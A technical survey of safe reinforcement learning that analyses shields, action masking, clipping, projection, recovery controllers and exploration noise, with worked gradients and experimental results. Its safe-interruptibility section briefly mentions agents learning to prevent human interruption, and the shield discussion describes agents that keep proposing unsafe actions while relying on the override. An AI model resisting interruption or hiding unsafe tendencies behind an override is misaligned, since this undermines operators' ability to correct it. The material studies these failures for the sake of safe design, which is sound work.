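For a softmax policy, the expected change in an action's score is proportional to

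$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)$$

where $r(a)$ is the recorded reward and $\bar r$ is the average. If the algorithm records proposed actions, this comes to 1/9 for the unsafe action, 1/9 for the good one and −2/9 for the poor one. The unsafe action gains as much as the good one. Training on the expected gradient ends with the agent proposing each of them half the time and earning the maximum reward.

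If the unsafe action starts with a higher probability than the good one, its lead grows. With starting probabilities of 50% for the unsafe action, 30% for the good one and 20% for the poor one, the changes are 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. In deterministic deployment, that agent would propose the unsafe action every time. Nobody would notice this from the agent's return until the override failed or an engineer removed it.

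The gradient here is correct for the return with the override on. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that, as a result, an agent trained with a shield that replaces its actions need not learn to avoid unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay on after training.

A penalty for each replacement breaks the tie. With a penalty of 0.5, the unsafe action's reward is 0.5, which equals the new average, so its score at first stays the same while the good action's score rises. As the average reward increases, the unsafe action's score starts to fall. A small penalty works slowly. With a penalty of 0.01, once the poor action has disappeared and the other two are equally likely, the unsafe action's score falls by only 0.0025 per unit of step size, compared with its initial rise of 0.11 without a penalty.

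A large penalty for interventions can change which behavior is optimal. Suppose one route earns a reward of 10 but leads to three interventions on average, and another earns 5 with none. At a penalty of 2 per intervention, the first route nets only 4, so the agent learns to take the second, even though the override would have kept it safe on the first.

Recording the executed action in an on-policy method gives erratic results because, unlike a valid policy gradient, the expected update depends on whether a constant is added to every reward. In the example, without subtracting an average, the expected changes are −0.22 for the unsafe action, 0.44 for the good one and −0.22 for the poor one, which favors the good action. If an engineer lowers every reward by 2, the best choice stays the same, but the changes become 0.44, −0.22 and −0.22, and the agent learns to propose the unsafe action.

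When a Q-learning agent learns only from the executed action, it never sees a result for the unsafe action it proposed, so its initial estimate for that action never changes. If that estimate started too high, the agent will keep proposing the action. Recording both actions adds a penalised entry for the unsafe one.

### Why masking leaves a valid gradient

Masking avoids the mismatch because the agent only ever proposes actions it can execute. It draws from a new policy that divides each allowed action's probability by the total for all allowed actions:

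$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\ \text{allowed}}\pi(b\mid s)}$$

Programs usually mask actions by replacing each forbidden action's score with a huge negative number before computing the softmax. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that the gradient computed with this mask is still a valid policy gradient. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy $\pi'$ is too. Since the agent's actions also come from $\pi'$, the policy-gradient formula applies to it. The argument requires the mask to depend only on the state, not on the policy's parameters.

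In one example, four equally likely actions all earn a reward of 1. Without a mask, drawing the first action changes the four scores by 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask forbids the third action, the changes are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the forbidden action's score stays the same.

An easy mistake here is to sample actions from the masked policy but differentiate the unmasked one. Huang and Ontañón tested this "naive" version in a simple strategy game where an agent harvests resources. It reached high scores, but its policy changed far more between updates than with correct masking. On the largest map, it needed 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for correct masking.

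Masking also leaves the agent partly dependent on the mask. In the three-action example, masking the unsafe action leaves its score unchanged during training. Suppose training raises the good action's score by 3 and lowers the poor one's by 3. The agent then picks the good action 99.8% of the time with the mask on, but if the mask is removed, it picks the unsafe action 4.7% of the time because training never lowered that action's score.

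The strategy game gave a similar result. Agents trained with the mask scored 40 on every map. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents chose a square without a usable unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. In this game, such a mistake only wastes a turn. The results come from four training runs per map, but the drop is large.

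### Why clipping adds noise

Clipping moves any setting outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. Suppose the cooling agent's mean setting is 95% and its standard deviation is 5 percentage points. About 16% of its draws exceed 100%, and all of these open the valve fully, so draws of 101% and 112% have the same effect on the building. But the usual update to the mean is proportional to $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which is 0.24 for the draw of 101% and 0.68 for the draw of 112%. This difference is unrelated to the outcome and only adds noise to learning.

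Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, remove this noise. For draws inside the range, their method uses the normal update. For draws beyond a limit, it differentiates the logarithm of the total probability of landing beyond that limit, instead of the density at the particular draw. With an upper limit $\beta$ and $z=(\beta-\mu)/\sigma$, every draw above the limit then contributes

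$$\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sigma\,(1-\Phi(z))}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. In the example this is 0.305, whether the draw was 101% or 112%.

The proof relies on 0.305 being exactly the average of the usual updates over all draws above the limit. Since all those draws lead to the same expected return, replacing their updates with the average leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Averaging also removes the variation among those updates, so the variance can only fall.

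The benefit depends on how often the agent exceeds the limit. If every setting led to the same return, the method would remove about 3% of the variance with the mean at 95% of the limit, 18% at 100%, and 53% at 105%. When combined with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, the method significantly improved learning on seven of ten simulated control tasks, with 50 training runs for each task. On a simulated humanoid trained for ten million steps, it raised the average return over training from 3,107 to 3,650.

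*Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) proves a result that covers clipping and any other fixed transformation applied to the agent's sampled action before it reaches the environment. Using the probability of the transformed action gives the same expected gradient as using the probability of the sampled action, with equal or lower variance. The reduction corresponds to the information in the sampled action that never affects the environment. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent samples a two-dimensional vector but only its direction matters, and ignoring the length cut the variance roughly in half.

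Both papers treat the executed action as valid on-policy data by also using its probability. Pairing the executed action with the original policy's density would bring back the bias. The lower variance does not stop the agent from depending on an override. In the three-action example, the method would differentiate the combined probability of the unsafe and good actions, which raises both scores equally. This removes the noise from the gradient, but the gradient still does not favor the good action over the unsafe one.

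### Why projection weakens the gradient

Projection to the nearest safe action has the same problem in several dimensions. Suppose the first part of a two-part command must not exceed 1. The commands (1.5, 0.2), (3, 0.2) and (10, 0.2) all become (1, 0.2). If the agent's mean command is (3, 0.2) and its noise is 0.1, practically every sampled command exceeds the limit. The agent can still learn about the second part, but the expected gradient for the first part is zero. If a first part of 0.5 would work better, the agent cannot find out. Near a corner, where two limits apply, the gradient can vanish in both directions.

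Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that projecting an agent's actions onto a safe set generally disrupts Q-learning. Suppose a valve may open to at most 60%, and the agent estimates values of 10 for a setting of 90%, 3 for 60% and 7 for 20%. It picks 90%, and the projection changes that to 60%, the lowest-valued of the three. They propose choosing the best action within the safe set directly, which here gives 20%. For policy-gradient methods, they show that simple corrections keep the gradient unbiased.

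Engineers can treat the projection as part of the environment, in which case the algorithm records the proposed action and its value function must learn that many proposals have the same result. They can also treat the projection as the last layer of the policy, so that the algorithm differentiates through it. For the command above, the derivative with respect to the first part is exactly zero.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare projection inside the policy with projection in the environment. They find that the information lost in projection does more harm inside the policy, because the projection's zero derivative enters the policy gradient directly. When projection is in the environment, an imperfect value function may still have some slope where the true one is flat. With suitable corrections, projection inside the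 policy can match or outperform projection in the environment.

One such correction penalizes the distance between the proposed and executed actions. If the agent proposes 3 and the limit is 1, a penalty of $w(3-1)^2$ has a slope of $4w$, which pushes the proposal back towards the limit. Once the proposal is inside the limit, the penalty is zero and only the ordinary gradient remains.

### Convergence under a fixed shield

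The proof that learning still converges under a shield is short. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. The agent then faces a new decision process with

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)),\qquad r'(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

If $\phi$ never changes, neither do these probabilities and rewards, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process. Any algorithm that converges in every such process therefore converges here. Tabular Q-learning, for example, finds the best policy if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. The same argument applies to a mask, which only shortens the list of actions.

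The shield may need memory to enforce rules such as the water tank's requirement that the valve hold each position for three seconds. The timer then has to be part of the state. If the agent cannot observe it, the same proposed action in the same apparent state can have different results depending on the timer, and the proof no longer applies.

Convergence also does not guarantee that the learned policy is independent of the shield. In the three-action example, proposing the unsafe action is one of the optimal policies in the shielded process, so an algorithm that converges to it is consistent with the theorem.

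The proof fails if the shield changes, because old experience no longer describes the current process. Suppose the replacement for a blocked proposal was worth 1 before an update to the shield and is worth 0 after it, while another action is worth 0.9. An agent that has averaged 10,000 old results will wrongly prefer the blocked proposal until 1,112 new results bring its estimate below 0.9.

If the shield eventually stops changing, the proof applies from that point, provided the agent keeps exploring and its step size still allows it to correct old errors. Brorholt and colleagues' shield, which is rebuilt every 1,000 runs, could settle in this way as its probability estimates improve. A gate based on a safety critic is harder to analyse if the critic learns from the agent's data. A change in the policy changes the data, which changes the gate, which changes the best policy, and the standard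 proof does not rule out endless cycling.

### Safe interruptibility

Sometimes engineers want an override to have no influence on what the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. The robot may learn that trips outside tend to end badly, and so stay indoors even in good weather. In other cases, an agent might learn to prevent the interruption.

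They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it ends up behaving as though they would never happen. Whether it does so depends on how the algorithm estimates the future. Q-learning updates towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)$$

and Sarsa towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of an action and $a'$ is the action the robot actually takes next.

Suppose going out the warehouse door is worth 10, turning back at the door is worth 2, and a person forces the robot back half the time. Sorting boxes inside is worth 8. If we ignore discounting and the reward for walking to the door, Sarsa's estimate of the walk's value is 6, the average of 10 and 2, so the robot stays inside. Q-learning's estimate is 10, because its formula uses the best next action whether or not the robot got to take it.

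Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the limit and that Sarsa is not. A small change to Sarsa's update fixes this by replacing the forced action with one drawn from the robot's own policy. In the example, a robot that would normally go out then also values the door at 10.

The result for Q-learning assumes that the algorithm records the executed action. If it recorded the proposed action, the interruptions would become part of the environment, and Q-learning would take them into account. The proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often without interruption, so the chance of an interruption may approach 1, but only slowly. A shield that always blocks an action violates this requirement, since the agent never finds out what the action does.

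Safe interruptibility can also conflict with reducing interventions. The Q-learning robot keeps heading out in the rain, so the person has to keep bringing it back. An engineer who wants the agent to avoid such situations has to add a penalty, deliberately making the agent respond to the override.

### When a recovery controller takes over

A fallback controller often keeps control for many steps, so its actions can make up much of the training data. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) derives a valid gradient for this case. The agent controls a robot while the robot is inside a safe region, and a separate recovery controller acts whenever it is outside.

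The recovery controller's behaviour does not depend on the agent's parameters $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient, just as the physics of the environment does in the ordinary policy-gradient formula. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R\sum_{t:\ s_t\ \text{in safe region}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

where $J_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected return of the agent and the recovery controller together. The return $R$ covers the whole run, including the recovery steps, but only the agent's own actions get an update.

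Importance sampling, the more common correction, multiplies each recovery step by the agent's probability of taking the action divided by the controller's. The new formula does not use this ratio, which is undefined when the controller is deterministic.

Daneshmand and colleagues also attribute the bias in earlier on-policy methods to recording the agent's proposed action during recovery. Under the basic formula, however, recording it adds noise but not bias if the agent draws a fresh action at each step and the controller ignores it, because an ignored action is unrelated to the return. Bias appears when the algorithm records the controller's action as if the agent had chosen it.

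The theorem applies only when the state alone determines who is in control. It does not cover a shield that reacts to the agent's proposed action, because the probability of an intervention then depends on $\theta$. For such a shield, recording the proposed action still gives a valid gradient.

The full SafeExplorer method adds two things to this gradient. It computes the value of recovery steps directly instead of learning it, and it trains the agent to imitate the controller's actions only from successful recoveries. In simulation, with ten training runs per robot, it reduced falls during training from 3,899 to 15 on a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah (a factor of about 255), from 37,600 to 866 on the four-legged Ant (about 43), and from 17,458 to 830 on a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog (about 21). Training the recovery controller also caused falls. When those are counted, the factors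 drop to 21, 2.0 and 2.8 if the controller is used only once.

The valid gradient was not enough by itself. These are the results on Ant, where the recovery controller often failed:

| Version | Reward | Falls in training |
|---|---|---|
| Treats recovery steps as the agent's own | 1,364 | 4,505 |
| Leaves recovery steps out of the gradient | 222 | 50,011 |
| Also computes recovery values directly | 174 | 35,481 |
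| Also imitates successful recoveries | 2,698 | 866 |

The two middle rows come from five runs each and the others from ten, but the differences are far too large to be explained by the number of runs. Leaving out the recovery steps removes the bias, but the agent then gets no updates about what to do in dangerous states and depends on a controller that often fails. Imitation teaches the agent what to do in those states. With recovery switched off after training, the full method's agent still earned 3,124 on Ant, compared with 1,215 for the next-best version.

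The robot dog still depended somewhat on the recovery controller at the end of training. The controller was active on about 5% of steps, and the agent received about 11% less reward without it. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gap is at most proportional to the share of time the unassisted agent would spend outside the safe region. The bound is very loose, with a constant of about 200,000 for their settings, but the results fit the pattern. On HalfCheetah and Ant, where the controller was hardly ever active by the end, the gap was close to zero.

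They also tested how the method copes with random disturbances by adding Gaussian noise to every action on HalfCheetah, including the recovery controller's:

| Standard deviation of added noise | Reward | Falls in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 |

Results varied widely between runs, so the small change at a noise level of 0.05 may be due to chance, but the decline at higher levels is clear. Because the noise disturbed the agent and its rescuer together, the test does not show which of them failed first. This noise also differs from exploration noise, which the agent can reduce as it learns.

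### Learning from corrected actions

SafeExplorer imitates only successful recoveries. A second study from 2026, *Rollout-Time Intervention* by Chen, Ding and colleagues, shows that how far a correction departs from what the agent would have done also matters. The study trains language models that carry out tasks with software tools, such as planning a route through a map service. If every attempt at a task fails, the system looks for a decisive mistake, rewrites that step and lets the attempt continue. The purpose is to create successful examples rather than to prevent harm, but the mathematical problem is the same because the training data now contain actions that the policy did not choose.

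The same language model normally makes the corrections, with access to the criteria for success. Another check rejects corrections that reveal those criteria or could not reasonably follow from what the agent had seen. A filter then discards corrections whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability that the original policy gives to each word or word fragment in the correction, so a perplexity of 5 corresponds to a typical probability of 20%. Very improbable actions cause erratic updates, and PPO-style algorithms, which limit how far the policy can move, may ignore them altogether.

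Chen and colleagues tried five thresholds on the navigation task with a small model, Qwen3-8B. A threshold of 0 rejected every correction, and the success rate hardly improved. At 3, the model learned well at first but then fell behind because the filter discarded too many useful corrections. A threshold of 5 gave the best final result. At 20, progress was the most erratic. With no threshold, the model improved steadily but levelled off clearly below the best result.

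The full method solved 57.3% of navigation tasks on a single attempt. Removing only the perplexity filter lowered this to 50.0%, and removing only the check for leaked criteria lowered it to 26.0%. Ordinary training without corrections reached 35.3%, so bad corrections were worse than none. On a customer-support task, removing the perplexity filter reduced the share of problems that the model solved on all four attempts from 31.6% to 18.4%.

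A model with 9 billion parameters learned less from the corrections of a more capable model with 397 billion parameters than from its own. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's corrections being further from what the smaller one would have written. A fallback controller on a physical machine may have the same drawback. Emergency braking can be the right action for safety and still be so unlike the agent's usual behaviour that a policy-gradient method learns little from it.

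## Experiments on exploration noise in simulation and on machines

The theorems on deterministic deployment are too loose to predict how much a particular agent's return or cost will change when exploration noise is turned off, but experiments can measure the change directly. Some compare agents trained with different noise, and others run the same trained agent with and without noise.

### Switching off the noise under a cost limit

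Montenegro and colleagues tested their 2025 algorithm for cost limits on two simulated robots, a snake-like Swimmer with two motors and a one-legged Hopper with three. Each motor accepts commands from −1 to 1. The noise had a variance between 0.01 and 1, or a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1. They trained five agents for each setting, each on 300,000 runs of 100 steps, with an average cost limit of 50 per run.

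The more noise an agent trained with, the more its cost changed when the noise was turned off. The change in return also grew with the level of action noise, but it grew with parameter noise only where the agent had learned a useful policy, which too much noise could prevent. An intermediate noise level gave the best deterministic policy within the cost limit, which fits the trade-off that Montenegro and colleagues described in 2024.

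The definition of cost explains part of the result. The cost is the distance by which a command exceeds the motors' range. Suppose a Swimmer policy has a mean command of zero for both motors. With a variance of 1, the noise alone produces a cost of about 31 per run, and switching it off brings the cost to zero. With a variance of 0.01, the range ends ten standard deviations from the mean, so the cost is practically zero with or without noise. This cost doesn't measure damage, because the simulator cuts each command back to the motors' range before using it.

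A second task shows the same effect more simply. The agent steers a point towards a target, and its cost is the sum of its two squared commands, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. Noise with a variance of 0.001 adds 0.001 to the expected cost of each step, or 0.05 over a run of 50 steps. That was a quarter of the 0.2 limit used in one experiment. Policies trained with action noise stayed under that limit once the noise was switched off. In a small grid world, by contrast, switching off the noise made almost no difference to return or cost.

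Exploration noise raises any penalty on large commands, so removing the noise lowers that penalty. A penalty that depends on where the machine operates can rise instead, as with the fan that settles at its resonant speed once the noise stops.

### Sampled and most likely actions in Atari games

For agents that choose from a list of actions, the direct comparison is between sampling an action from the policy and always taking the most likely one. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, made this comparison on eight Atari games. They trained five agents per game with PPO for ten million steps each, then ran each agent for 100 episodes with each of eleven ways of choosing actions.

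Several of these ways change the policy's temperature, a number that divides all the action scores before the softmax. A temperature of 1 is ordinary sampling. At 0.1, an action that the policy preferred by 60% to 40% gets a probability of 98%, but a preference of 51% to 49% only becomes 60% to 40%. The agent therefore stays random mainly where it has almost no preference. These are the average scores:

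| Game | Most likely action | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.1 | Effect of switching from sampling to the most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | 984 | −5% |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | 98.1 | +2% |
| Breakout | 154 | 205 | 198 | −25% |
| Enduro | 775 | 678 | 787 | +14% |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | 21.4 | −3% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 13,740 | 31,318 | +66% |
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | +1% |
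| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | 3,778 | +62% |

Jang and colleagues report that some randomness beat deterministic play in five of the eight games. That count favours randomness because it compares deterministic play with the best of ten alternatives, chosen separately for each game after the scores were known. Compared with ordinary sampling, deterministic play scored higher in five games and lower in three. It scored much higher in Qbert and Kung-Fu Master, and much lower only in Breakout.

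The low temperature beat deterministic play by 29% in Breakout and 37% in Kung-Fu Master, and it was never more than about 3% worse. One plausible reason, which Jang and colleagues also suggest, is that a deterministic agent can get stuck in a loop, like the corridor robot that keeps bumping into the same wall. Early researchers on Atari agents made about 5% of actions random during tests to prevent such loops.

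In Kung-Fu Master, the deterministic agents scored higher on average than the sampling agents, but their lowest-scoring episode earned 3,400 points, compared with 5,800 for the sampling agents. An operator who cares about the worst case might prefer the sampling policy despite its lower average.

With only five agents per game, one unusual training run can shift an average noticeably, even though each figure is based on 500 episodes. The paper appeared in a general computing journal, the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Science and Applications*, rather than a specialist machine-learning venue. Its full tables still make the scores useful, but its explanation of them is weak. Jang and colleagues blame the losses from sampling on the critic, the network that predicts future reward, because unlikely actions usually turned out worse than it had predicted. A simpler explanation is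 that sampling sometimes picks a worse action. Even a perfect critic would produce the pattern they saw. Suppose a policy takes a good action worth 10 with probability 90% and a poor one worth 0 otherwise. The correct prediction is 9, and the poor action always falls 9 short of it. A trained PPO agent also doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so the critic's errors cannot lower its score.

### How much noise to train with, and what kind

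In the largest study of training noise, *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues trained 14,400 agents with four algorithms on six simulated tasks, repeating most settings 20 times. They always scored the policy with the added noise off, so their results show how training noise affects a policy in deterministic deployment. The algorithms are off-policy, however, so the results may not carry over exactly to the policy-gradient methods in the theorems.

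The experiments compared Gaussian noise, which is independent at every step, with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts because each value is the previous one pulled slightly towards zero plus a small random change. The noise scale ranged from 0.1 to 1.7, where 1 is half the width of the action range.

| Task | Correlation of noise scale with score | Best scale | Better kind of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
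| Hopper | −0.87 | 0.1 | Drifting (0.27) |
| Walker2D, a two-legged walker | −0.81 | 0.1 | No clear difference |
| Reacher, an arm reaching for a target | −0.56 | 0.1 or 0.5 | Independent (0.87) |
| Half-Cheetah | −0.35 | 0.5 | No clear difference |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.27 | 0.5 to 1.7 | No clear difference |
| Mountain-Car | 0.58 | 1.7 | Drifting (0.47) |

The last column gives effect sizes, the difference between the two average scores measured in standard deviations. The correlations come from agents whose noise stayed constant throughout training.

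Some tasks need a lot of exploration noise. In Mountain-Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. Each push reduces the reward, and the only large reward is at the top, so an agent that has never reached the top learns to sit still. Hopper, by contrast, calls for little noise. One bad command can topple the robot and end the run, so a noisy agent collects little experience of hopping well.

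For most tasks, the scale of the noise mattered more than its type. Hollenstein and colleagues also tried reducing the noise to zero during training, either linearly or along an S-shaped curve. Each schedule performed significantly better than constant noise on four of the six tasks and worse on one. The schedules also tended to make repeated training runs more alike. In 2022 most software libraries for these algorithms didn't include such schedules, although they were already standard for agents that choose from a list of actions.

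### Schedules that follow performance

A fixed schedule can reduce the noise before the agent has found a good policy. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, tie the noise to the agent's progress instead. Their method sets a minimum standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\min}=\sigma_0\,(1-g)$$

where $g$ is the agent's recent average score on the task as a share of the best possible score. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.5, an agent at 20% of the best score must keep a standard deviation of at least 0.4, and one at 80% may reduce it to 0.1. For actions from a list, the method limits the gap between the highest and lowest action scores, which gives every action a minimum probability. Near the best performance, that minimum becomes tiny. With eleven actions and the suggested final gap of 15, it is about one in 33 million.

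Yan and colleagues developed the method partly because of a weakness in entropy bonuses. A widely used version of soft actor-critic (SAC) adjusts the bonus until the policy's average entropy matches a fixed target. A Gaussian action has entropy $\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e})$, so a target of −1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.089. If a command of 1 moves a gripper by 10 cm, the noise typically moves it by almost 9 mm, far too much for putting a peg in a tight hole. The same target may be too low early in training, when the agent still has to find the hole. Switching off the noise after training stops the gripper from wobbling, but the agent will have had little practice at fine movements.

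Yan and colleagues report that the method learned faster and more stably than strong existing methods on simulated four-legged and humanoid robots, and that its final performance was as good or better. The method requires an estimate of the best possible score. If that estimate is 100 but the robot can only reach 80, the minimum noise never falls below a fifth of $\sigma_0$.

Linking the minimum noise to performance could be dangerous in an agent that keeps learning in live use. If a worn bearing lowers the score, $g$ falls and the minimum noise rises, so the damaged machine gets rougher commands. An operator would need a separate upper limit on the noise.

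### Why independent noise shakes motors

A simulated motor can follow a new random command at every step without wearing out, but in a real motor such rapid changes load the gears, heat the windings and make the whole machine vibrate. If the noise is independent at each step with standard deviation $\sigma$, the change between steps has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a command range from −1 to 1, the command typically jumps by 0.71, more than a third of the range, even when the robot is meant to stand still.

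Drifting noise changes the command much more gradually. With the settings that Hollenstein and colleagues used, the same $\sigma$ changes it by only about 0.05 per step, although after 100 steps it has typically drifted by 0.47.

However, smooth noise takes the machine further from its starting point. Suppose each command sets a speed. Independent disturbances largely cancel out, so 100 steps typically move the machine only as far as ten steps in one direction at speed $\sigma$. With the drifting noise, 100 steps typically move it as far as 55 such steps. This helps the car get out of its valley, but it also makes a robot arm reach a wall sooner. In the 2022 experiments, drifting noise made the agents visit a wider range of states on five of the six tasks.

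State-dependent exploration also avoids the shaking. Hollenstein and colleagues describe a method that computes the disturbance as a function of the state and changes the function's parameters at random between runs. For example, the disturbance might be a joint's angle times a random weight. If the weight is 0.5 and the angle changes by 0.01 in one step, the disturbance changes by only 0.005. Within a run, the same state always produces the same disturbance, so the risk resembles that of parameter noise.

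Antonin Raffin, Jens Kober and Freek Stulp developed this idea for real robots in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their version can also draw new parameters every few steps, which lets engineers trade smoothness against variety. They trained directly on three machines: an elastic robot moved by tendons, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled car. They measured roughness as the average squared change between successive commands, as a percentage of the squared command range. A constant command scores 0, and one that jumps between its limits at every step scores 100. With $\sigma=0.5$, independent noise around a constant command scores about 12, and the drifting noise about 0.06. A low score means less shaking, but it can't be used to tell how much longer a gearbox will last.

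### The tokamak controller

Some machines are too fast and too expensive for learning by trial and error. A tokamak confines plasma, an extremely hot gas, with magnetic fields, and its controller must constantly adjust the coils that produce them. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues trained a policy for this task in a simulator. They then ran it on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, where it controlled 19 coils and issued commands 10,000 times a second.

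The policy was Gaussian during training, but on the machine it always used its mean. The team also checked this deterministic version's performance in advance. With the noise left on, the policy would have made 190,000 random draws a second, so a one-in-a-million disturbance would have occurred about every five seconds.

The policy held and shaped real plasmas, so deterministic deployment can work on a demanding machine. But the team didn't run the noisy policy on the tokamak for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much difference the noise would have made.

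### Rare accidents

None of these experiments could reliably detect a rare accident. If an agent completes $n$ independent runs without one, the upper 95% confidence limit on its accident rate is still about $3/n$. For 500 runs, the number used for each Atari average, that limit is 0.6%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 runs without an accident. With five-minute runs on a single robot, that would take about 104 days without a break.

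The number of trained agents also matters. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous policy, five agents will all be safe 59% of the time, and twenty agents 12% of the time. Testing one agent for longer does not help, because it shows nothing about the next agent the same method produces.

Researchers can run long tests in a simulator because a simulated Hopper can fall thousands of times without damage, but these tests cannot reveal motor burnout if the simulator doesn't model motor heating. A real robot may need repairs after a single fall, so researchers usually keep robots away from the conditions in which the worst accidents would happen.

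## Experiments that compare ways of overriding actions

The theory shows that an override can help an agent learn, slow its learning or leave it dependent on the override, but it does not predict which will happen in a given task. To find out, researchers train agents on the same simulated task with different overrides, or with none, and compare the results.

### The first shields and the delivery drone

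In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in grid worlds, a driving simulator, the game Seaquest and the water tank. In the driving test, the shield prevented every crash. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the agent could also give the shield a ranked list of actions instead of a single one. The shield then executed the highest-ranked safe action, or a random safe action if nothing on the list was safe. These experiments mainly compared agents with and without a shield, so they provide little evidence about whether masking, replacement or projection works best.

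The 2025 review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* contains two demonstrations that use masks and PPO with a delivery drone on a grid. In the first, a second drone shares the airspace, and the shield is designed on the assumption that this drone is trying to cause a collision. On average over five training runs, the shielded agent learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

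The second demonstration is the windy flight past buildings described earlier. Agents with a risk limit of 3% or 5% learned faster and earned more reward than an agent without a shield. They also did better than an agent whose shield allowed no risk.

The two gaps have different causes. A mask only removes options, so any route open to the shielded drone was also open to the unshielded one. The unshielded drone must have earned less because it had not found the better route, or because its random moves near the walls lost it points. More training or less random movement might have closed that gap. The other gap arose because the zero-risk shield closed the passage between the buildings. The drone had to take a longer route, and no amount of training could recover the reward it lost by doing so.

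### Masking, replacement and projection on the same tasks

In the 2023 version of their study, Krasowski and colleagues used the same safe set and safety check for all three kinds of override, so that only the correction differed. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. The other was to keep a drone, which could move only in a vertical plane, hovering at a fixed point despite small random forces.

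The experiments used five learning algorithms: SAC, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, TD3 (another off-policy method for continuous actions) and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning). Each combination had ten training runs, each lasting 60,000 steps on the pendulum or 200,000 on the drone.

Masking normally removes actions from a list, so continuous actions required a new kind of mask. This mask scales the agent's whole range of commands down to fit inside the safe range. If commands run from −1 to 1 and only those from −0.4 to 0.4 are safe, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The reduced range must have the same centre as the full one, so the mask can exclude safe commands. If everything from −0.2 to 1 is safe, the mask still allows only −0.2 to 0.2, a third of the safe range.

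No protected agent broke the safety limits. On the pendulum, most combinations ended with almost the same score and no interventions. The drone separated the methods more clearly. These are averages of the trained agents' results over the five algorithms, with scores closer to zero being better:

| Override | Score without penalty | Intervention rate | Score with penalty | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
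| Replacement with a random safe action | −0.18 | 8% | −0.16 | 6% |
| Replacement with a failsafe action | −0.23 | 20% | −0.19 | 4% |
| Projection | −0.24 | 37% | −0.21 | 24% |

Leaving out SAC, masking and projection both averaged −0.25 without a penalty, against −0.19 for random replacement.

The ranking of the overrides varied by algorithm. Masking did best with TD3, at −0.16, and worst with continuous PPO, at −0.43. The algorithm also mattered more than the override. With random replacement and no penalty, scores ranged from −0.05 for DQN to −0.39 for continuous PPO. Without an override, continuous PPO, SAC and TD3 scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of 94% to 96%. But PPO choosing from a list of actions learned to hover without violations and scored −0.11, as well as it did under the best override.

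Projection probably intervened so often because it moves an unsafe command only to the edge of the safe range. The drone then tends to have fewer safe commands on the next step, so its next proposed command is more likely to be unsafe too. Krasowski and colleagues saw the safe range shrink quickly after a few consecutive corrections. Small rounding errors also made some projection problems unsolvable, so the program had to use an earlier solution or a failsafe controller.

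The penalty was a fixed deduction for each refused action. It helped most when PPO with discrete actions was trained under projection, where it cut the intervention rate from 46% to 2% and improved the score from −0.34 to −0.24. But PPO with continuous actions scored slightly worse with the penalty than without it, under both projection and failsafe replacement.

The results also support the theoretical warning against recording the executed action in an on-policy method. When PPO with a list of actions recorded the executed action under random replacement, its score fell from −0.13 to −0.42 and the override acted on 82% of steps instead of 2%. SAC, which is off-policy, scored −0.15 either way. Krasowski and colleagues conclude from their training curves that recording the executed action helps projection. Among the trained drones, it helped only the three off-policy algorithms, and both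 versions of PPO did worse.

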